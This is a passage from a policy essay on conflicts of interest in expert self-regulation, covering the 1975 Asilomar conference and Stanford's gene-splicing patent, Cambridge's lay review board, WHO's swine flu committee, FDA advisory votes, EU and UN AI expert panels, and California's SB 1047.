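Berg's planning group met in April 1974 without a plasmid specialist. According to the journalist John Lear, whose account Fredrickson cites, Cohen feared that the group would restrict his field and spare others, and threatened to publish his own letter. Berg then invited him to sign the group's letter, and later invited Boyer and two other scientists.

Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the moratorium.

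### The Asilomar conference

About 150 scientists met from February 24 to 27, 1975, at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg had the final say on the invitations. Sixteen journalists could attend if they filed no stories until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, a virologist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told the opening session that if the participants could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

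Self-interest does not neatly predict who wanted stricter rules. The plasmid panel, which included Cohen, wrote the most restrictive of the three draft reports, even though the report largely covered its own members' work. The animal virus panel proposed that most of its experiments go ahead under existing precautions for cancer viruses. One member, Andrew Lewis, dissented and wanted safer carriers first, and a day later the panel moved towards his position.

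The scientists' expertise also had a gap. They knew how to splice genes, but the danger under discussion was infectious disease. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist who had dealt with epidemics, asked the members of the plasmid panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic. They conceded that they probably had too little experience.

On the third evening a group of lawyers explained negligence and strict liability, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the research. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to unite and finish the job themselves. The organisers worked through the night on a provisional statement, and the participants approved it the next day. Only four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, who protested that he could not support a text without seeing its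 wording.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched precautions to four levels of estimated risk. These ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench at the lowest level to working behind air locks and showering before leaving at the highest. Riskier experiments also required "biological containment", the use of bacteria and carriers too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Some work remained off limits, including the cloning of toxin genes and of DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The organisers wanted protection to be strictest at the start and expected to adjust it as knowledge improved.

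NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. NIH issued full guidelines on June 23, 1976, after public meetings.

### What the scientists stood to gain, and what it cost them

The scientists' most obvious interest was in resuming their research. The law professor Alexander Capron, who spoke at Asilomar, told Michigan Public (2025) that the participants were mostly excited about doing the research, although the organisers had called the meeting because of the research's dangers. The scientists also wanted to keep politicians out of the laboratory.

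Few of the scientists knew about the patent. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reconstructs its history from Stanford's files. Niels Reimers, who managed licensing for Stanford, read in the New York Times that bacteria might one day make insulin, and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to apply. Cohen disclosed the invention to the university on June 24, 1974, a month before the publication of the letter he and Boyer signed calling for a moratorium. Stanford filed the application in November, during the moratorium.

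Berg had no share in the patent but knew about it before the conference. On February 10, 1975, two weeks before the opening, Reimers reported to a Stanford administrator on talks with the university's biochemists about how Stanford's motives would look to other scientists if it sought a patent while advising them to "go slow." One option was to drop the application. Stanford kept it, and Berg did not disclose it. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) says he let the participants work "in the dark" about the money at stake. One scientist whom Stanford had left off the list of inventors asked Cohen about the application at the conference, and recalled that Cohen refused to discuss it.

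Cohen told Stanford's patent attorney that he would not gain personally and that the university deserved the income more than private companies did. The patents had more than 200 licensees and earned the two universities over $100 million, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, fourteen months after Asilomar, and Cohen became an adviser to another company, Cetus.

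Cobb (2025) argues in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that if news of the patent had come out in time, people would have seen self-regulation as a way of getting rich quick. Berg's fear that the news would derail the safety discussion was therefore reasonable, and a collapsed conference might have left the work without any rules. But the participants were entitled to decide whether the patent mattered. They could have taken Cohen's interest into account when he spoke about plasmids, and hiding it gave later critics grounds to doubt the whole exercise.

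The scientists also sacrificed some of their own research by postponing experiments they wanted to do in a field where being first mattered a great deal. Berg had shelved his own three years before asking others to do the same. When research resumed, many of them needed high-containment laboratories, which were scarce. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) quotes a letter to a senator in which Berg called the episode "nightmarish and disastrous" for himself and many colleagues. By 1977 Berg hardly had time for research. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and another signatory, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response."

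Sacrifices like these signal sincerity, and later experiments have tested how far such signals persuade people. This sacrifice was limited, because the two banned categories did not include putting ordinary animal genes into bacteria, which was the route to products such as insulin. The letter's signers only urged caution there. Neither of the inventors, Cohen and Boyer, attended the April meeting, so the omission should not be read as a loophole made for them. The Asilomar rules then closed most of this gap by requiring weakened bacteria and moderate-risk laboratories for cloning DNA from warm-blooded animals.

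### Invitations, agenda and the role of NIH

The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, whose objections Fredrickson summarises, criticised the organisers for how they chose participants, limited the discussion and handled dissent, and for leaving out the public. He thought they could have asked health organisations for nominations, issued an open call for papers and brought in environmental and occupational health groups. He admitted that they might then have lost control of the issues.

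The case of Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, shows how the organisers chose participants. Yi writes that when an organiser asked Signer about the risks of hybrid organisms, he proposed also discussing eugenics and control over the direction of research. He was not invited. Signer and eight colleagues in Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent the conference an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Participants received copies on the third day but never formally discussed it. However, Berg seems to have invited another signatory, Jonathan Beckwith, who did not come.

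Baltimore ruled out two subjects at the start, genetic engineering of human beings and military uses, because he thought arguments over ethics and politics would obscure the technical discussion. A non-scientist who took part recalls, in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), that participants and scholars who met again 25 years later agreed the conference had succeeded only because of this narrowing. They were probably right, but it left a serious danger undiscussed. Cobb notes that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme and that members of its friendly delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. The conference also held no session on commerce, although researchers from companies such as Merck and General Electric attended.

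Senator Edward Kennedy, who held hearings on the new genetics two months later, thought it commendable that the scientists had considered the consequences of their work, but he complained that they had been making public policy in private. Scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. Under Robert Dahl's distinction between delegating authority and giving it up, the difficulty is that nobody had delegated this authority to them.

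NIH could supply the missing authority, but it had an interest of its own. It funded most of the research it would now regulate, and Fredrickson explains that public support for its budget depended on the expectation of cures. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless Again*, calls Asilomar "an inherently political event" designed to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls. Wright belongs to Biosafety Now, which campaigns on laboratory safety, so she also has a position to defend. At the time, Roy Curtiss, a scientist in the field who had urged tighter restrictions in 1974, similarly told an NIH hearing that people might see researchers as having vested interests in the guidelines, and suggested consulting a wider range of people.

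The guidelines NIH published broadly followed the scientific experts' recommendations. They applied only to research that NIH supported, so a company using its own money could ignore them. Yi also points to a breach of the rules at Boyer's university during the race to clone insulin, and sees little evidence for Stanford's claim that patents would help regulate the technology.

### Lay review in Cambridge

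The most thorough outside check on the guidelines came from Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT. In the summer of 1976, after two hearings, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt to the more hazardous experiments and asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

Sullivan explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people had suggested a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted knowledgeable scientists. He rejected that too, because the scientists were divided and he doubted he could find any without fixed views. He also mentioned the problems that arise when scientists with an interest in experimentation control it.

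So he picked residents "from different walks of life," including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nun from a Catholic hospital and a public health nurse. Though it was called a lay board, the city's health commissioner chaired it and another member was a doctor specialising in infectious diseases. None of the members did biological research. Sullivan had chosen them personally, so the board's independence from the universities depended on his judgment.

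They had to decide whether research at the P3 level, the second-highest level of physical containment, might harm public health in the city. They could hire consultants, inspect laboratory designs and obtain reports from the universities' own safety committees. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would, according to Cambridge Day. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that they took 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours.

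On December 21, 1976, the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both told The Harvard Crimson that they were impressed by the board's work. On February 7, 1977, the council voted nine to none to make the proposals law. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had tried to ban the research entirely, joined the majority once his amendment failed.

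The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) went further than the federal rules in several ways:

- It covered every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it.
- University safety committees had to include laboratory technicians' representatives and at least one outsider from the community, whom a city board approved.
- Laboratories had to test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, try to detect whether they had colonised workers, and report unusual illnesses.
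- A new city committee could visit laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close them down.
- Experiments more hazardous than those the board had considered were forbidden, and if NIH later relaxed its requirements for an experiment, the city committee had to approve the change.

That last provision became important in January 1980, when NIH lowered the containment requirements for some experiments with a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80 percent of all studies (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Many researchers no longer had to send NIH the details of their work, but in Cambridge people outside the field still had to agree.

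The board's verdict is some of the best evidence that the scientists' own rules were reasonable. Residents with no research to protect examined the rules for months and made them only slightly stricter. They depended on scientists for their facts, and according to Cambridge Day, supporters of the research had the more polished case. But the scientists disagreed in public, and most of the evidence was open to anyone. A citizens' board would have found it much harder to judge results that a single laboratory kept private.

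Lay review did not widen the agenda much. Sullivan had asked about public health in one city, so the board had no mandate to decide who should own the technology or whether anyone should alter human genes. However, the council revived the board in 1980 to study commercial manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). The rules did not drive the industry away. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local regulation around Boston enabled commercial biotechnology there, and the area now has the densest cluster of such companies in the world.

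### Self-restraint or a bid for control

Historians who see Asilomar as responsible self-restraint can point to its timing. In 1974 hardly anyone outside biology was worried about recombinant DNA. Time's *Doomsday* observed that newspapers paid little attention to it until the conference, and then ran scare headlines. The scientists could have said nothing if they had only wanted to avoid outside control, but they published their doubts and so created much of the political risk they then had to fight.

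Events after the letter strengthen the less flattering reading. Cobb writes that most participants accepted reform because they feared harsher federal action. Several signatories then campaigned against legislation. Watson regretted the moratorium and opposed any law, and Cohen was heavily involved in resisting one. In New York, Governor Hugh Carey vetoed a restrictive bill in the summer of 1977 after biologists, including Norton Zinder, another signatory, lobbied against it. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) describes the lobbying as furious. Kennedy's federal bill would have created a commission to license and inspect laboratories and fine violators up to $10,000 a day. It also failed, though partly because two House committee chairmen disliked each other.

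This does not prove regulatory capture by Carpenter and Moss's strict test. The scientists clearly meant to keep control within NIH, and in New York their lobbying probably worked. But a critic would also have to show that the public was worse off under the NIH guidelines than it would have been under Kennedy's commission. The later loosening of the rules does not show this, because a conference at Falmouth in 1977 had concluded that the usual laboratory strain was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ, and the Asilomar organisers had said from the start that precautions should change with the evidence. Fredrickson sensibly refuses to count the absence of disasters since then in the scientists' favour, because nobody at Asilomar could have foreseen it.

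The two readings conflict less than their supporters suggest. Berg and his colleagues seem to have been sincere about the hazards and also determined that people like themselves should manage them. Their interest biased the choice of regulator more than it biased the rules. A technical review of the rules would miss this kind of bias, since a reviewer could approve every containment level without asking why NIH was in charge.

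### The fiftieth anniversary

In February 2025 some 300 people returned to Asilomar for a meeting called "The Spirit of Asilomar." Cernea Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, reports that the historian Luis Campos, one of the organisers, opened with three rival accounts of the 1975 conference: a model of ethical self-government, a needless disruption of science, or an elitist and self-serving attempt to escape oversight. The organisers invited many of the groups missing from the first conference, including social scientists, activists, Indigenous people and 60 younger researchers. With so many interests present, the participants could not agree on a single set of rules. They produced 27 statements, each of which needed support from about 30 participants.

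One of the most detailed dealt with artificial intelligence in biotechnology and proposed ways to prevent misuse. Others have drawn the comparison with AI more broadly. AI researchers held their own conference at Asilomar in 2017, and people now ask whether each powerful technology has reached its "Asilomar moment." Cobb doubts that AI can still have one. He thinks people should debate a technology before it is commercialized, because large financial interests make it very hard to restrict afterwards. In February 1975 the financial interest in recombinant DNA was mostly a pending patent application, but even that was enough that Berg did not tell the people he had invited about it.

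## Expert committees with industry ties: pandemic flu, drug approval and AI ethics

Berg could keep quiet about Stanford's patent because no rule required a scientist in his position to disclose it. The World Health Organization (WHO), the American drug regulator and the European Commission all asked their expert advisers to declare their interests, but each still relied on people whose employers or clients stood to gain from the advice. The harm this did depended partly on the ties themselves and partly on who knew about them.

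### Swine flu and the secret committee

On June 11, 2009, Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, announced that a new influenza virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", had started a pandemic. She had consulted an Emergency Committee, as international health regulations required. A great deal of money depended on the announcement, because it raised WHO's alert to Phase 6, the highest level, at which some governments' vaccine contracts took effect. The virus turned out to be mild for most people. A year later, governments were trying to get out of the contracts, and antiviral drugs worth billions of dollars lay unused in warehouses.

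The committee had 16 members, but WHO named only the chair, John Mackenzie. A spokesman said secrecy protected the others from outside influence. *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), an investigation for the British Medical Journal (BMJ) and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, identified three more members. One of them, Arnold Monto, had received $3,000 in speaker's fees from the drug company GlaxoSmithKline in 2009. The other two had no personal financial ties, though one worked for a British institute that deals closely with vaccine makers.

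The ties behind WHO's earlier advice were more troubling. In 2004 it published guidelines saying that countries planning to use antivirals in a pandemic would need to stockpile them in advance. Fred Hayden wrote the section on antivirals while Roche, the maker of the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying him for lectures and consultancy. Monto and Karl Nicholson wrote two other sections, and both had taken money from Roche and GlaxoSmithKline. They had declared this in medical journals, and Hayden said he had filled in a declaration for WHO, but none of this appeared in the guidelines. WHO's rules, published a year earlier, recommended that experts stay out of work that their interests affected. When the journalists asked to see the declarations, Chan's office refused.

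In June 2010 a committee of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, approved a critical report by the British politician Paul Flynn. He complained of poor transparency and blamed the handling of the pandemic for wasted public money, distorted health priorities and unjustified fear. Chan replied in a letter, "At no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision-making" (Mara, 2010, *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*). Fung and Thompson call this defence motive denial. It was especially weak here because outsiders did not know who had advised her.

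### What the Fineberg review found

WHO had by then set up a review under Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine. His committee read internal documents and questioned drug company representatives as well as critics, including Flynn and the BMJ's editor. Its report, published in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), largely cleared WHO of misconduct, finding no malfeasance and no evidence that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, its advice or decisions.

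The reviewers argued that a body that wanted to enrich vaccine makers would have hurried to declare Phase 6, but WHO waited until the virus was undeniably spreading through communities in several regions. The early evidence was also alarming. In one study of Mexican hospitals, 58 of 899 patients became critically ill, and 41 percent of those 58 died. The reviewers thought that public health's habit of caution when many lives may be at risk explained WHO's behaviour better than hidden payments did.

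The argument from timing is persuasive. The failure to find any attempt at influence is weaker evidence, since influence can be unconscious. Neither point shows whether the 2004 guidelines would have been different if written by people not paid by industry. They could have been more cautious. A Finnish official who had assessed Tamiflu for the European regulator told Cohen and Carter that its effects were clear but not very impressive, and that trials had not shown whether it prevented serious complications.

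On transparency, Fineberg's committee found against WHO:

- Keeping the members' names secret was an understandable attempt to shield them, but it fed suspicion that WHO had something to hide. The practice suited one-day consultations better than a committee that sat for many months.
- Five members and an adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest. WHO judged none of them serious enough to exclude anyone, but published them only on August 10, 2010, when it declared the pandemic over.
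- A WHO web page had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", although the official definition depended only on spread. WHO changed the wording without notice or explanation, which looked like a secret change of definition.
- Before raising the alert from Phase 4 to Phase 5, WHO consulted only some of the committee.

WHO concealed ties that it considered minor, and people imagined worse ones. Some of the suspicion fell wrongly on WHO's permanent vaccine advisory group, which did publish its members' names and summaries of their interests. Its chair, David Salisbury, told Cohen and Carter that journalists had abused its members over decisions they had no part in.

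The reviewers wanted WHO to publish each proposed member's name, background and relationships, and to let the public comment during a probationary period. They also asked for an ethics officer and for clear standards on when a conflict disqualifies someone and when WHO may make an exception. They would have kept the discussions confidential, and argued that the confidentiality made openness about appointments more important.

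The review also had a conflict-of-interest problem. Cohen and Carter found that 13 of its 29 members were on the roster of experts from which WHO drew the Emergency Committee. Mackenzie was originally one of the reviewers, but he later resigned and gave evidence to the review. A panel this close to WHO might have been inclined to excuse it, which is a reason to trust the panel's criticisms of WHO more than its findings in WHO's favor.

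### How experts with company ties vote

Nobody can measure whether industry ties swayed sixteen people who advised in private. Advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allow a better test, because they vote on the record and the agency records their members' financial interests. A committee might vote on whether a new drug's benefits justify approval, and the FDA then decides.

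The FDA usually follows its advisory committees' votes. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, reports that when the two disagreed, the FDA was more likely than its advisers to favour approval. In an earlier case, from 1999, advisers voted 13 to 4 against GlaxoSmithKline's flu drug Relenza, but FDA managers approved it. A former FDA statistician told Cohen and Carter that the managers wanted something on the market in case of a pandemic.

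In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), health policy researcher Genevieve Pham-Kanter examined 15,739 votes that 1,379 committee members cast at 379 drug meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared members with financial ties to members without them, and estimated how much each kind of tie changed the odds of a vote for the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The p-value is the probability of getting an odds ratio at least as far from 1 as the one observed if the tie had no effect.

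| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Chance of voting for the sponsor, if an untied member's chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 54% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 83% |

*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2014) found that committee members who owned a stake only in a drug's sponsor, or gave paid talks only for it, were more likely to vote in its favour. Members who took honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members with no financial ties. About half of the meetings included at least one member with a financial conflict, and at the median meeting about 13 percent of those present had one.

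The study shows an association, which may arise because payment makes experts more favourable to a drug or because companies recruit advisers who already like their products. The vote leans the same way in either case, so the distinction hardly matters to someone choosing a fair panel. But it does matter for remedies, because an expert who gave up the payments might still hold the views that led the company to recruit them.

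The finding about multiple ties is also uncertain. Pham-Kanter found no sign of bias among members with several ties, but given the p-value, the true odds ratio could plausibly be from about 0.8 to 1.75. That range includes the 1.49 for members tied only to the sponsor, so the data cannot rule out a moderate bias.

Other researchers think the overall effect is small in practice. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes work by Joseph Golec and James Cooper, who used share prices to estimate how investors expected each committee to vote. Committees with conflicted members made up most of the sample but produced only 42 percent of the approvals that surprised the market. These committees recommended approval 70.0 percent of the time, compared with 69.1 percent for committees without conflicts.

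But investors can read the FDA's disclosures too, so they may have expected a biased vote and not been surprised by it. A few biased members also matter most when a panel is nearly evenly split. *Red Tape Tightrope* (2014) discusses a panel that voted 15 to 11 to keep the contraceptives Yaz and Yasmin on the market. At least four members had ties to the manufacturer, Bayer, and all four voted with the majority, so the vote would have been tied without them.

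### Should every tie exclude an expert?

Pham-Kanter's results count against a ban on everyone with an industry tie, because it would remove members who seem to vote much like colleagues without ties, and some of them would be hard to replace. Golec points out in *Surprising Conflicts of Advisory Committee Speakers* that conflicted members tend to have more expertise, possibly because drug companies look for leading specialists to run their trials. Pham-Kanter's results also support strict treatment of anyone who owns part of the sponsor or sits on its advisory board and has no similar tie to a rival. Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Kanter, told AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask* that conflicts can matter a great deal but that the response has to depend on the nature of the tie.

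Barbara Mintzes, a drug policy researcher interviewed by Cohen and Carter, suggested a compromise in which a committee could question experts who work with industry but not appoint them as members. The committee could then draw on most of their knowledge without giving them a vote.

American law comes fairly close to a ban on advisers with financial conflicts. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the current rules. Committee members may not take part in a meeting that could affect their own finances or those of a spouse or child. They report their interests on a confidential form beforehand, and if FDA staff find a conflict, the member must withdraw or obtain a waiver. The agency can grant a waiver if the need for the member's expertise outweighs the potential conflict, or if the interest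 is too small to be likely to affect the member's work. It must publish the type and size of the interest, and its reasons for the waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting.

A separate procedure covers relationships that would lead a reasonable person to question a member's impartiality, such as close ties to someone with a stake in the result. The FDA can also authorise these members to take part, but federal ethics regulations generally prevent it from publishing the details.

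Congress capped the number of waivers in 2007 and removed the cap in 2012. Waivers have stayed rare, going to between zero and almost 4 percent of meeting participants each year from 2015 to 2024. The GAO examined 17 meetings of the committees that review opioids, for which the FDA issued 496 invitations. Members withdrew 15 times, seven received authorisations, and one received a waiver. That member held $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing firms, less than 5 percent of the member's investments outside real estate.

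The public cannot see how the FDA decides that an interest amounts to a conflict. The agency withdrew its published ten-step procedure in 2019, intending to update it, and had not replaced it by March 2026, although the 2012 law requires such guidance. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, agreed with the GAO that the agency should set a date for publishing the new guidance and explain its current practice in the meantime.

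The rules also miss some interests. The journal *Science* looked at doctors who had advised on 28 drugs between 2008 and 2014 and found that drug companies had often paid them, or supported their research, after the vote. A form filled in before a meeting can't list money that hasn't yet been offered. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that the FDA has given less attention to patient and consumer representatives who belong to groups that drug companies fund.

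### Red lines in Brussels

The European Commission gave industry representatives seats on the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which it asked to write ethics guidelines in 2018. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 of the 52 members as coming from companies such as Google, Nokia, Airbus and IBM, and 26, half the group, when they included trade associations. Only four members were specialists in ethics, and ten represented organisations for consumer protection and civil rights. The software company SAP had an employee in the group, belonged to a trade association that also had a seat, and had the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, on its supervisory board.

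These affiliations were public, so the group avoided WHO's mistake, but other interests were less visible. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that the Commission refused a request for the members' declarations of independence because they contained personal data. It also reports that Access Now, one of the few civil society organisations in the group, received money from technology companies.

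The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member, gave the fullest account of how industry affected the text. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, their proposed red lines included research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry members then pressed to have the term removed. The final guidelines contained neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" and instead described tensions between principles, which developers should weigh and document. Metzinger (2019) told a meeting at the European Parliament that industry had strongly dominated the guidelines.

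Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, supported this account and said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure the phrase was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. On the day the guidelines appeared, she praised them in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019) as a "breakthrough" by a very diverse group and said she believed strongly in that diversity, but she did not address the red lines.

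Other disputes did not set industry members against everyone else. Metzinger and some colleagues had also drafted a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become intelligent enough to act independently. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if it stayed in. The group reduced it to a footnote, which said that many members thought such risks unrealistic. Floridi had recently been due to advise Google on ethics, but scholars with no such connection also rejected the subject at the time. Metzinger had an intellectual stake in the passages he wrote. So did Haggstrom (2019), who had helped him draft text that the group did not use and then endorsed his criticism in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. And one of the two people who drew up the red lines worked for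 a company.

The AI ethics case offers the clearest sign of the three that interested members changed the advice. People in the room described a specific deletion, and anyone can confirm that the words are missing. However, the witnesses who named those responsible had lost the argument, and the public record does not include the other side's reasons. A company could sincerely believe that a total ban on identifying faces would also prohibit harmless uses.

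Most of the industry members, like openly paid lobbyists, may not have had a conflict of interest in the strict sense. The problem was mixing people who spoke for employers with people who spoke for themselves, and publishing the result as experts' ethical judgment. If the Commission had called the same document a negotiated agreement between business, academics and consumer groups, readers would have known how to interpret it.

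In an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world. By "ethics washing" he meant that companies prolong ethical debate to delay binding law. The delay was limited in this case. The EU's AI Act of 2024, which elected politicians voted on, restored several of the missing red lines by banning social scoring and some uses of facial recognition.

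### Independence rules for AI panels in 2026

The AI Act also created a scientific panel with a narrower membership. The panel was appointed on June 1, 2026, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an overview on a website devoted to the Act. Its 60 experts advise the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, and can formally alert the Office to systemic risks from general-purpose models. The United Nations also has a panel, whose 40 members were appointed by the General Assembly in February 2026 for three years. This panel reviews existing research and publishes an annual report, but has no part in enforcing any law.

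| | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | No employment by, or contract with, an AI provider that could affect independence, for the whole term | Open to experts from companies as well as universities, governments and civil society |
| Disclosure | A declaration of interests, which the public can read | All conflicts of interest, at nomination and throughout the term |
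| Recusal | Left to procedures that the AI Office must set up to manage and prevent conflicts | Not covered by the resolution's clause on conflicts |

The EU's eligibility rule comes from the European Commission's *Article 10 Independence, impartiality and objectivity* (2025), part of the regulation that set up the panel. The duties to publish declarations and manage conflicts are in Article 68 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act. The eligibility rule would now exclude most of the company employees in the 2018 group. Its ban on jobs and contracts lasts only for the expert's term, which Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* (2025) gives as two years, renewable. The ban does not by itself stop an expert from joining a developer afterwards, the same gap that Science found in the American drug rules. The rule also doesn't mention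 shares, or grants that a developer pays to an expert's university. The public declaration should reveal any such interests an expert already has, but the AI Office must then decide what to do about them.

The UN relies much more on disclosure. An earlier draft, UN (2025), only encouraged candidates to disclose their conflicts of interest, while the resolution that the UN General Assembly (2025) adopted in August requires them to disclose financial, professional and personal interests. The clause does not specify whether the public may see these disclosures or which interests would disqualify a candidate. Members must commit to scientific independence, but a developer's employee could make that commitment and still help draft a chapter on the employer's products.

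The UN panel can reasonably have looser rules than the EU panel, because governments are free to ignore its report, while an alert from the EU panel may lead the AI Office to act against a particular company. Even so, disclosure alone leaves readers to allow for any conflict of interest themselves, and experiments suggest that they do not always know how.

Pham-Kanter's finding about multiple ties may also be a poor guide for AI. On a drug panel, a decision that helps the sponsor often hurts its competitors, so an expert who works for all of them has reasons to lean either way. Frontier developers compete too, but a panel on AI risk often considers questions on which they share an interest, such as how demanding safety tests should be. An expert who advises five of them might therefore lean further towards the industry than one who advises a single company.

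Governments can also divide the loyalties of experts on an international panel. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine supported the panel but warned of a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated. Guterres (2026), in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, stressed that members serve in a personal capacity and that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Still, experts who live under a government, or depend on it for a salary, may find it hard to keep a promise not to take its instructions.

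## California's AI safety bills and the charge of regulatory capture

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most capable AI models. OpenAI then had the best-known model in the world, and many people suspected that it wanted to hinder its competitors. Wei and colleagues note that most people who talk about regulatory capture in AI mean that established firms support strict rules, such as licences, to keep newcomers out.

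California's AI safety bills soon made it possible to test the suspicion of regulatory capture. Most of the companies and campaigners involved spoke openly for themselves, unlike the experts who advised WHO or the European Commission, so anyone can compare what they asked for with what the bills required.

### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archive copy of the final text, shows how few companies the bill would have reached. The bill covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also applied to a company that adapted someone else's covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

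Before training such a model, a developer would have to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety and security protocol. Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. The penalty for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $10 million if the computing cost $100 million, and 30 percent for later violations.

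A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's auditing rules and any change to the computing threshold. One seat was for someone from the AI industry, but no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) named trade associations, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, as the main opponents. The committee called the requirements "not onerous" and pointed out that the bill created no licensing regime.

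OpenAI opposed SB 1047 anyway (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). That fits poorly with the theory that Altman wanted regulation as a barrier to entry. The bill would have applied to OpenAI and a handful of rivals, and to almost no one else. But it would have given OpenAI little protection from newcomers, who would have needed no permission to start, and it would have exposed the company to audits and lawsuits. A company might sincerely want a licence that it expects to get and still oppose a law that can punish it.

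Others did not always take the position their obvious interests suggested either. Elon Musk supported the bill, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), although his company, xAI, was building large models. The rules would have bound his competitors too. Fortune (2024) listed the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI scientist Fei-Fei Li among the critics. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups and had announced in 2023 that it would fund like-minded candidates. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), called the requirements premature and feared they would duplicate federal work.

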